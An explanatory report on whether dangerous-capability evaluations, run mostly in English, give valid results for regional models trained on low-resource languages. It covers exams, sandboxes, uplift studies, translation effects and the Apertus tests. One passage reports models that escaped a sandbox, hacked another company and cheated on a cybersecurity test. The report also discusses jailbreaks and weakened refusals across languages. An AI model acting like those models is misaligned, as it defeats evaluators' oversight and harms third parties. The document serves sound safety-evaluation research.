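# Do dangerous-capability evaluations give valid results for models built for low-resource languages?

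## What do these evaluations test, and what is a model built for a low-resource language?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network, making a biological weapon or swaying public opinion on a large scale. AI developers run these tests on their strongest models, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly all the tests are in English. Several countries now have language models made mainly for their own languages, and some of those languages have very little digital text to train a model on. It is unclear what evaluators can learn about such a model from an English test or a translation of one.

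### What a score decides

The largest developers publish frameworks that name the capabilities they worry about and the steps they will take if a model has one. They then test each new model for these capabilities. If the model scores low, the developer concludes that the capability is missing, which is called a rule-out, and releases the model with ordinary precautions. If the model scores high, or just high enough to leave doubt, the developer tests further, adds protections, limits who may use the model or holds it back.

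*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), frames the question in terms of added risk: how much closer does the model bring a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has? A raw score alone can't answer this, because a virologist with a laboratory and a novice with a laptop have different skills and resources, and the same model may help one a great deal and the other hardly at all. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out the best a model can do, so a capable model can score low if testers give up early.

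A false rule-out is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm delays the developer and loses it some customers, but a false rule-out lets a dangerous model reach the public. If the developer has published the model's weights (the files that anyone can download and run), nobody can recall the copies.

### Exams, sandboxes and experiments on people

Multiple-choice exams are the cheapest tests to run. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known public one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so guessing at random scores about 25%. The questions are based on threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack would proceed. For a cyberattack, the steps include reconnaissance, finding a weakness, exploiting it and keeping control of the machine.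 For a biological weapon, they include choosing an agent, then designing, building and testing it. Academics and consultants wrote questions on what an attacker would need to know for these steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

Publishing questions about how to make weapons could easily help people make them, so Li and colleagues asked instead about research that precedes the dangerous knowledge, topics closely related to it, and components of it. They withheld 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish and used them to check the public ones. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team removed hazardous knowledge from the models. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the more sensitive ones, though it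 comes from two models and one language.

Scoring WMDP takes no human judgement. The tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable letter as its answer. Interpreting the score is harder. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they note that a model with a high score may still be unable to turn its knowledge into a working plan. Developers rely on the inference from a low score whenever they rule out a dangerous capability. That inference can fail if the model reads the language of the test poorly, because it may then miss a virology question for that reason rather than because it knows no virology.

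Agent tasks test whether a model can act on what it knows. The tester gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal to reach inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Cybench, for example, sets problems from hacking competitions. A program can usually check whether the model succeeded. These tests resemble a real attack more closely than an exam does, but the tools can also let a model cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their sandbox. According to the company's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, they exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score obtained this way overstates the model's skill at the set task, although the break-in itself shows considerable skill at hacking real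 systems.

Studies of people with and without the model measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, not the chance of success, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (a made-up figure), odds 4.7 times as high would mean success for about 54% of the group with the model. Writing a feasible protocol also doesn't show that a person could carry it out. CSIS compares this result with a trial of 153 participants in a real laboratory, which found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-step procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak reassurance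 about the much stronger models of late 2026. Both results depend on what the comparison group could do without the model, and what people can find without it varies by language.

Persuasion experiments also need human participants. Researchers typically ask people for their view on an issue, randomly assign them to a conversation with the model or a comparison condition, and then ask again. One group might talk to a chatbot that argues for a carbon tax while the other reads a leaflet making the same case. The result is the difference in how far the two groups' views shift. However, the experimenter supplies the audience, so these experiments don't test whether someone could reach one. According to CSIS, political influence remains difficult even for someone who can generate propaganda at scale, because it also requires an audience and a platform.

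### Capability and safeguard

Evaluators distinguish a model's capability, which is what it is able to do, from its safeguards, which make the model or the product around it refuse or block harmful requests. Safeguards include training the model to decline and running a separate filter over questions and answers. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a virus gives the user no more help than one that doesn't know how, but a person who gets past the refusal can use the first model's full capability, while the second needs no safeguard because it has no such capability.

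Li and colleagues faced this distinction when they tried to remove hazardous knowledge from models, a procedure called unlearning. Afterward, the models scored near chance on WMDP, but a model can keep knowledge that does not show in its answers. To check for this, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations for half the questions and tested whether it could recover the right answers to the other half. It did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that unlearning removed the knowledge rather than just hiding it, at least as far as a simple classifier can detect.

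Work on language and AI safety has mostly concerned safeguards. A typical finding is that a model refuses a request in English but complies with the same request in a language that got little safety training. That is a real weakness, but a model that agrees to help in Khmer might still help badly. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for the developers of the most advanced models. Its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that safety performance can degrade outside English and that the cause remains unclear. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The fault may lie in the model, in the filters around it, or in both, so the brief advises testing the model and the deployed product separately to find out which needs fixing.

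### What makes a language low-resource

Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers on language technology and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, whose speakers number from a few hundred to more than a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) traces the definitions in use to four concerns: a community's social and political position, its human and digital resources, the existing tools and descriptions of the language, and how much say its speakers have over the technology. The narrow sense, a language with little digital text available for training, is the useful one for judging what a model could have learned.

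The usual yardstick is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on for training data. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a language-proficiency test from the language-services company RWS, list speaker numbers next to each language's share of the pages in one 2026 crawl. A selection from their thirty languages:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of crawled pages |
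|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06% |
| Korean | 80 | 0.84% |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its share of pages. Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers as Basque but the same share. Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, has nearly four times the share of Tagalog, which has 80 million. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low share to the Philippine internet being largely in English. Common Crawl collected 2.16 billion pages in October 2026. If the shares in the table held for that crawl, it would contain almost 900 million pages in English, about a million in Tamil and about 2,000 in Fijian.

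Page counts vary so widely that researchers usually use their logarithm, which treats a step from a thousand pages to ten thousand the same as one from a million to ten million. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical problem-solving in 15 languages, measures resource level this way. Across the languages in M-GATE, translation quality correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share.

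Common Crawl's page counts are a rough measure of how much text a language has. The software that labels the pages can recognise only 160 languages, according to Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation, so most of the world's languages aren't counted. Burkert and colleagues say the counts are probably too low for languages in non-Latin scripts. Tamil's low share of pages may therefore be partly a measurement error, although the error would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap between its share of pages and its share of the world's speakers. Page counts also don't measure the quality of the text or include text that never reached the open web.

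Massoud and Ahmadi use a broader measure, scoring 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on a weighted mix of six resources: text collections, translated sentence pairs, published grammars, dictionaries, models and benchmarks. Nearly 74% of the languages score below 10, and more than half of that group score zero. Only 2.4% reach 50. They include benchmarks because they consider any claim about a model's ability in a language unverifiable when no benchmark covers that language, and this applies directly to capability testing.

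### Three ways to build a regional model

A regional model is one trained or adapted mainly for the non-English languages of one country or region. Developers build these models in quite different ways, and the method affects what a test can be expected to find.

Some developers train a model from scratch on many languages. The clearest current example is Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS, though it is only loosely "regional" because it covers languages from around the world. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the first version, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text in more than 1,000 languages. The October 2026 version is the same model trained further on text, images and audio. Apertus is not built on another developer's model, so an evaluator cannot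 look up how a parent model performed.

Continued pretraining is a much cheaper method. It means taking an existing model, usually one centred on English or Chinese, and training it further on text in the target languages. AI Singapore used it for *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a family of models for Southeast Asia built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. The smaller of the two base models was trained on another 150 billion tokens, a hundredth of the number used for the first Apertus, in less than five days on 32 processors. After this and a later round of training, its score on a suite of Southeast Asian language tests rose from 46 to 52, and the larger model's rose from 49 to 63.

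SEA-LION's developers mixed code, mathematics and scientific reasoning into the new training text so that the model would keep the useful skills it had inherited. The same mix should also preserve harmful skills. If Nemotron 3 can write a working exploit, SEA-LION very likely can too, at least in English. The model also inherits Nemotron's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. *SEA-LION-v4.8* describes this as a bottleneck that more training text cannot fully make up for. The model may therefore have a skill but use it poorly in Tamil.

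The name of a regional model family also doesn't show which base model was used. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that the previous SEA-LION generation had one version built on Google's Gemma 3 and another on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the other.

Large national models in well-resourced languages form another category. K-EXAONE, from the South Korean firm LG AI Research, has 236 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the smaller Apertus. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used language models to imitate Korean survey respondents, chose K-EXAONE as its example of an open-weight model developed in Korea. The government has also called for proposals for a "sovereign AI foundation model project", according to *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test for web-browsing agents. Korean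 has about 17 times Tamil's share of the crawl, and Burkert and colleagues place it in their top tier because the leading AI companies invest in it. A valid test result for K-EXAONE would therefore provide little evidence about a small model for Khmer.

Apertus, SEA-LION and K-EXAONE all have public weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without an outside filter and retrain it until it stops refusing. The decision to release it therefore depends less on safeguards and more on what the model can do.

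These models differ from an English-centred model prompted in Tamil. When an English-centred model is tested in English and then in Tamil, only the language of the questions changes. If the score drops, the model evidently has the knowledge, given its English answers, and the drop reflects how well it can use that knowledge in Tamil. A regional model offers no such baseline. Its knowledge may differ from an English-centred model's, and English may be its weaker language or, as is quite possible with SEA-LION, still its strongest. Much of the evidence about language and dangerous capabilities comes from English-centred models prompted in other languages, so it applies to regional models only by inference.

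### How far the tests are in English

In 2024 an essay in TIME objected that the main tests of advanced AI were "confined to English", and said the gap was most striking in research on biological weapons. Studies by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation had recently concluded that the models of the day gave an attacker no more help than a search engine would, but hardly anyone had run such a study in another language. The essay made a good argument, though without data, that the same answer could give more uplift to a person who reads only Pashto, because that person has much poorer search results to fall back on. It did not suggest that a model would give more dangerous answers in Pashto or Russian.

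Counts of safety research in general also show a focus on English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2025 review of nearly 300 publications that found the language gap was growing. Most of this research covers topics such as toxic language and refusals, so the figures are only indirect evidence about tests for weapons or hacking.

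The most direct statement available on these evaluations is the Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026, which comes from the developers' side. It describes evaluations and public benchmarks for advanced cyber and CBRN capabilities as "especially concentrated in English". Even multilingual safety benchmarks mostly cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum also raises a possibility that the TIME essay set aside: some technical knowledge circulates mainly in other languages, so testing only in English may understate what a model can provide. Like the essay, though, the brief focuses on adversaries who prompt a leading developer's model in another language. Neither says much about models built for those languages.

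## What would make an English test valid for a model trained mainly on another language?

The easiest way to test a regional model is to run existing English evaluations on it. Whether the results are useful depends on what the evaluator concludes from them. In educational and psychological testing theory, validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test score. Because validity applies to the conclusion rather than the test, the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. For example, a school that uses a mathematics exam both to grade its pupils and to predict which of them would make good engineers needs separate evidence for each use.

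*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes two main threats to a test's validity. Scores may depend on something other than the skill in question, or the test may leave out part of that skill. An English test can have both faults for a model trained mainly on Indonesian. The model may misread the questions, and the test may leave out what the model learned from Indonesian sources.

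*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends that evaluators write down the exact inference they want to make and the conditions it requires, then narrow the inference if they can't support those conditions. An evaluator with an English score usually wants to infer either that the model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks one, and these two inferences require very different conditions.

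### High scores and low scores

If a regional model scores high on an English test, its weak English hardly matters, because its English was evidently good enough to answer the questions. The usual reasons to doubt a high score, such as cheating, are no stronger for a regional model than for any other. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do.

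A low score is harder to interpret, because testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from a test of whether models could exploit one class of software flaw. In the first published results, GPT-4 Turbo, an English-centred model, exploited 5% of the flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several.

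Prompting a regional model in English is a choice of elicitation method, even if testers don't see it as one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks developers to publish results as lower bounds and disclose those conditions. For a regional model, those conditions should include the language of the prompts.

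### The best score over all languages

The argument can be put formally. Let s(L, e) be the model's score in language L with elicitation method e. For misuse, the quantity that matters is the highest of these scores:

D = max s(L, e), over all languages L and elicitation methods e

D is the maximum score and not the average because an attacker needs only one combination that works, and can translate the output afterward with another tool. The English score is one of the scores included in that maximum, so it can't be higher than D. If the English score reaches the danger threshold T, D does too, but D may still reach T when the English score falls short. To rule out the capability from a low English score, the evaluator needs the further premise that no other language or method would raise the score enough to reach T.

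Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a regional model scores 35% in English and 55% in its main language. A tester with only the English score, which is 15 points below the threshold, would rule out the capability. This would be a mistake, because D is at least 55%. Averaging the two scores would give 45% and lead to the same mistake.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes leaving a safety buffer, so that a model triggers a response before it reaches the dangerous level, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative margins because testers may underestimate a model. A buffer covers the gap between languages only if it is larger than the gap, and nobody can know how large the gap is without testing in both languages. In the example, a developer that set its threshold at 40% instead of 50% would still miss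 the problem.

Chance also affects these comparisons. On a 100-question test, a score of 55% has a standard error of about 5 points, so luck could explain why it is above the threshold but could hardly explain the whole 20-point difference from English. An evaluator who tests ten languages and reports the best result will tend to overstate D, because luck has often raised the highest of several noisy scores. Retesting the best language on new questions largely removes this bias.

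English results can be enough for a regional model such as SEA-LION, whose strongest language may still be English. An evaluator could check this by comparing the model's English and Tamil scores on harmless material, such as ordinary chemistry and programming. If the model does better in English, a low English score on dangerous chemistry is stronger evidence that it lacks that capability. The score is still weak evidence about anything the model learned only from Tamil text.

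Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about rule-outs in general. They argue that no test can establish an upper limit on a model's capability, because nobody can show that the testers found the best possible method. Taken strictly, this would make every rule-out invalid, in any language. However, they allow an exception for misuse, where evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at getting results out of the model. The limit then only has to hold for the methods attackers could plausibly try, which are far fewer. This standard is still hard to meet when the weights are public, because attackers have much the same access as the evaluators. A team that tests a Khmer model only in English doesn't meet it, since any Khmer speaker can try something the team did not.

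A developer can also add protections without concluding that the model needs them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, an English-centred model, under stricter protections than its earlier models. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out because the model's scores were clearly higher. Anthropic reported in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection. It has since put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview. This kind of precaution works only if the developer recognises that its evidence is inconclusive, which it may not do when a regional model gets a low score in English.

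### Whether two versions of a test are equally hard

Comparing 35% in English with 55% in another language makes sense only if the two versions of the test are equally hard. If the translator gave away some answers, the 55% would be too high. If the translation is clumsy, a model could score 35% in both languages and still be much more capable in its main language.

Psychologists have the same problem when they give a questionnaire in several languages. They need it to have measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the underlying trait tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. *Measurement Invariance of Screening Measures of Anxiety, Depression, and Level of Functioning*, a study of older adults in four languages, explains the weaker degrees of invariance. Configural invariance means that the questions group together in the same way in each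 language, for instance that all seven questions on an anxiety scale reflect one underlying trait. Metric invariance also requires each question to be about as closely related to the trait in every language. Scalar invariance, which is stronger, also requires people with the same level of the trait to get the same average score on each question, whichever language they answer in.

A questionnaire can have the weaker kinds of measurement invariance without the strongest. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples and found configural and metric invariance on all its scales, but not scalar invariance. Researchers could therefore compare how the traits were related within each sample, but had to be cautious about saying one sample scored higher than the other. A capability threshold needs scalar invariance,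 because an evaluator who sets a 50% threshold on the English version of a test and applies it to a translation is assuming that 50% means the same thing on both.

Invariance can fail on particular questions. A question may be harder in one language than in another for test-takers of equal ability, which is called differential item functioning. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) measured how common this is in translated tests of language models. They gave about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and a general-knowledge exam in seven. After adjusting for the overall difficulty of each language, they found that 48.3% of the mathematics problems they tested and 31.8% of the exam questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English originals. Swahili had the highest rate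 on the exam, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on the mathematics problems, at 63%.

Across both tests, translation changed a typical model's chance of answering a question correctly by an average of about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points on the questions with significant shifts. The total score may change much less, because some questions can become easier while others become harder. The total becomes inaccurate when the shifts are mostly in one direction or the test is short.

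Dhar and colleagues also found that translation affects the ranking of models much less than it affects individual questions. They chose half the questions by their difficulty in one language, then ranked the models by their scores on that half in another language. The ranking was close to the full test's, with a typical rank correlation of 0.95 on the mathematics and 0.88 on the exam. A translated test can therefore still help show which of two models is better at Swahili. But a rule-out compares a model with a fixed threshold, and a translation that makes every question harder can push every model below that threshold without changing their ranking.

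### Separating the model from the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the reasons why a model behaves differently in different languages. They studied refusals of harmful requests, using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Their equation for the probability that a model responds safely is:

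P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty, more when ability is greater and less when difficulty is greater. The other symbols carry over from refusals to correct answers:

| Symbol | In the refusal test of Zhang and colleagues | In a capability test |
|---|---|---|
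| θ | The model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests | The model's skill at the subject |
| δ | How much more or less safe this model is in this language than in English | How much more or less skilled this model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard it is to respond safely to this prompt in English | How hard this question is in English |
| γ | The added difficulty of this language for all models and prompts | The added difficulty of this language for all models and questions |
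| τ | The further difficulty of this prompt in this language | The further difficulty of this question in this language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | How sharply the question separates skilled models from unskilled ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero for English. The term τ, the differential item functioning, is what remains after the equation accounts for the model, the question and the language as a whole.

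For example, a model with θ = 1 and δ = 0 has probability σ(1), or 73%, of correctly answering an English question with α = 1 and β = 0. If the question is translated into a language with γ = 0.5, and the translation is poor, with τ = 0.7, the probability falls to σ(1 − 1.2), or 45%, even though the model's ability is the same. The difficulty of the language alone would have lowered it to 62%, and the poor translation accounts for the rest.

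A regional model may be more skilled in its main language than in English, which means a positive δ. With δ = 1, the same model, which answers the English question correctly 73% of the time, would score 88% on an equally easy version in its main language. But it would score only 69% on the translated question, which is harder, so comparing the two tests would make the model look slightly worse in its main language when it is much better. If the threshold were 75% and all the questions behaved like this one, both the English test and the translated test would lead to a false rule-out.

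That conclusion assumes that γ and τ are faults of the test. If a language has a high γ because models handle it badly, an attacker who writes in that language will have the same difficulty, and correcting for it would overstate the danger. We can't tell from the equation whether the language or a badly written set of questions is responsible, because either would produce a high γ.

### What the refusal study found

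Zhang and colleagues used 315 harmful prompts, each in 10 languages (English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese). They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, none of them built for a low-resource language. They varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are, which produced 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt 10 times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe. In a sample of 300, its grades matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

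English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, although earlier work had suggested that models would be least safe in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek, but only two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave very similarly, so there are fewer than 61 independent cases, but English was also least safe for six of the 16 models when each was counted at a single setting. On a second set of prompts, English was least safe for 22 of 53 configurations. Changing the reference language made little difference.

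Some prompts were much harder to handle safely in one language than their English difficulty and the general effect of the language would predict. Javanese and Swahili had the most such prompts. Translation quality, whether scored by software or by native speakers, explained only about 1% of the variation in this gap (τ), although a few serious mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. The software scores agreed only weakly with the native speakers' ratings, which would hide part of any real relationship between translation quality and τ. But the speakers' own ratings, which covered Chinese, Thai and Bengali, were even less closely related to τ.

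The native speakers also looked at 30 prompts that had extreme values of τ despite a perfect translation. They judged that 12 of these prompts either involved an idea foreign to the culture or lost their threatening tone in the other language. The sample is small, and these two problems explain fewer than half of the cases. Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so most of the variation was specific to individual prompts. An evaluator therefore can't correct a translated test by adding a fixed number of points for each language.

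### Why anchor items are hard to choose

To estimate τ, researchers need some questions that they can assume are equally hard in both languages, known as anchor items. If models score lower in Swahili than in English, they may be less able in Swahili, or the Swahili questions may all be harder, and the answers fit both explanations equally well. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows this algebraically. If any constant is added to one group's average ability, and the difficulty of every question is adjusted for that group to compensate, the equations predict the same answers. Holding the difficulty of even one question fixed removes the ambiguity.

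Nobody knows in advance which questions are unaffected by language, and finding out requires the common scale that the anchors are supposed to provide. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Anchor Point Selection* that the usual methods get around this by assuming either that most questions are unaffected or that the shifts in difficulty cancel out. With real data, researchers can't check whether the choice of anchors worked.

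The standard methods failed for Zhang and colleagues. A prompt could be stable in Thai but not in Swahili, and they found no prompt that was stable in all 10 languages once they had removed those that nearly every model, or almost none, handled safely. They instead ranked the remaining prompts by how much each one's behaviour differed from its behaviour in English, averaged over the other languages, and took the 40 with the smallest differences. They set their statistical model to keep τ close to zero for these 40 without forcing it to be exactly zero.

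They tested this procedure on simulated data in which they had decided which prompts were affected by language. With half the prompts affected, and equal numbers made harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. When all the affected prompts became harder, 60% were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. In a simulation meant to resemble their real data, 27% were bad, though they caution that this isn't independent confirmation because they built the simulation from their own estimates.

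The one-sided case is worrying for low-resource languages because, if the available translators or translation software are poor, most errors will probably make questions harder. The assumption that most questions are unaffected also looks doubtful for these languages. Dhar and colleagues used the most stable quarter of their questions as anchors and found significant shifts in 69% of the rest of the Swahili exam, or about half of the whole exam.

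Questions that consist mostly of code or formulas are natural candidates for anchors because they contain little to translate. Results from Dhar and colleagues give this idea some support. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages about which questions were hardest was 0.65 for science and medicine and 0.56 for other subjects. The difference is modest, so an evaluator would still need bilingual experts to check each anchor.

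### From refusals to capabilities

Zhang and colleagues measured refusal, which is a safeguard rather than a capability. Their method also works for capability tests, because it needs only a set of answers marked as successes or failures, but their findings may not carry over. Developers train models to refuse, and do so unevenly across languages, whereas a model's knowledge of virology comes from all of its training data. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations, meaning that those models complied most often in English, but this doesn't show whether they are also most capable in English. A regional model could show the opposite pattern on either measure.

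The equation also needs two changes for capability tests. It gives each model a single general ability, which suited the refusals because models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. But a model can be good at programming and poor at virology, so a capability test would need a separate θ for each subject. The equation must also allow for guessing on multiple-choice exams. With four options, guessing raises the 73% and 45% in the earlier example to 80% and 59%, which makes the gap between languages look smaller than it is.

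Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their equation predicted responses left out of the analysis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they left out responses at random, including τ raised the score from 0.89 to 0.94. When they left out a whole language, the score was 0.875 with or without τ. An evaluator therefore can't use results in Thai and Vietnamese to find out which questions have gone wrong in Khmer, and has to collect answers in Khmer from a good number of models.

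## Which dangerous-capability tests have been run on regional models?

Much of the safety material in developers' technical reports on regional models covers refusals, bias or toxic language, which concern safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. The Apertus team also tried to find out what its model could contribute to a weapon.

### What the Apertus team tested

The first version of Apertus came in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, assumed that users could train away any refusals because the weights are public. They therefore relied on the model being unable to give harmful answers, and did not try to harden it against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Their training data excluded toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out. None of these filters targeted virology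 or hacking, so the model's inability to give harmful answers on those subjects had to be tested.

| Test | What it measures | Languages | Result for the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Whether the model goes along with harmful requests | English | Complied with 10.3% of direct requests and 36.2% with human-written jailbreaks |
| LinguaSafe | Whether the model recognises and handles harmful content | 12 | Scores from 38 to 58 (lower is better), with small differences between languages |
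| Spot test on weapons | Whether a jailbroken model gives useful help with improvised weapons | Several, unnamed | Nothing more useful than other quickly available sources |
| Spot test on military tactics | Whether a jailbroken model gives useful combat advice | Unnamed | Nothing detailed enough to be useful |
| Spot test on disinformation | Whether generated text can pass as human | Several low-resource languages, unnamed | Software or readers could tell |

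HarmBench and LinguaSafe test safeguards. HarmBench includes requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cybercrime, but the published score is a total over eight categories, including harassment and copyright. In at least part of LinguaSafe, the model has to pick out the unsafe prompts from a list of five. A model could do well or badly at this regardless of what it knows about making weapons. In LinguaSafe's crime category, the larger model's scores ran from 38.1 in Vietnamese to 44.0 in Korean, with English at 39.1. These scores are reassuringly close, but the 12 languages tested are a small sample of the 1,811 in the training data.

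The weapons test comes closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. The team used a jailbroken model so that refusals wouldn't hide its capabilities. When they asked for instructions for making weapons at home, the model returned fragments that named worrying ingredients and might convince a layperson, but nothing complete or specific enough to improve on other sources. The team then described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked the model to predict the outcome. In every language tested, it gave general safety warnings but never identified that the procedure could produce a weapon. The team judged the risk to be "sufficiently mitigated".

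Removing the refusals first was the right choice for a model with public weights, and the comparison with other sources is a rough measure of uplift. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, name the languages or describe how they graded the answers. Outsiders can't judge whether another language or method would have done better, because they don't know which ones the team tried. The paper also doesn't say whether the other sources were in English or in the language of the prompt, which could change the answer for someone who reads only Amharic. The test covered improvised weapons, so it doesn't show how much the model knows about growing or modifying a virus.

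The disinformation test was the only one designed around the model's strength in smaller languages. The team reasoned that if Apertus writes a language better than earlier models did, propagandists could use it too. They found that common detection software flagged the model's texts but not human-written ones. In the languages with the least text, the output was odd enough for readers to notice without software. These findings show that people could identify the text as artificial, but the test didn't measure whether it changed their minds, as persuasion experiments do. Readers also don't usually run detection software on what they read, and the oddities may disappear as the model improves. All these results are for the first version of Apertus, not Apertus 1.5.

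None of the spot tests covered hacking. One test outside the three domains did find a difference between languages. Apertus usually declined to confirm false medical claims, but it declined less reliably in lower-resource languages. The team concluded that this risk needs more systematic testing.

### English refusal scores for other regional models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran HarmBench on other developers' models, several of them regional. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with. It includes Llama 3.3, an English-centred model from Meta, for comparison.

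| Model | Built mainly for | Direct requests | With human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | Arabic | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | European languages | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European languages | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spanish, Catalan and other European languages | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| Apertus 70B | Many languages | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Minerva 7B | Italian | 23.8 | 35.9 |
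| Teuken 7B | Official EU languages | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 24.7 | 41.6 |

The scores vary far too much to conclude that regional models as a group refuse less than English-centred ones. EuroLLM and ALLaM complied far less often than Llama did. But the requests were in English, which is not the main language the regional models were built for, and their refusals may be weaker or stronger in Arabic or Catalan.

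Teuken complied with more than half of the direct requests but with fewer once a jailbreak was added, which is odd because jailbreaks are meant to increase compliance. The jailbreak prompts may have been too long and convoluted for a small model to follow. If so, some of the apparent caution in this table reflects a lack of ability, and a more capable model trained on the same data could comply more often. Either way, the scores don't show whether the instructions a model gave would have worked.

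### Jais and HyperCLOVA X

The Jais models, developed in the United Arab Emirates, are among the most capable built for Arabic. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six of them, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Its overview and list of contributions do not mention a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, although its evaluation includes a section on safety. The developers built the six models by continued pretraining of K2 Horizon, an open model family from the institute that develops Jais. They trained the models to plan long tasks, search the web and operate a terminal, which are much the same skills a cyberattack draws on, and tested these skills on eleven benchmarks, nine in English and two in Arabic.

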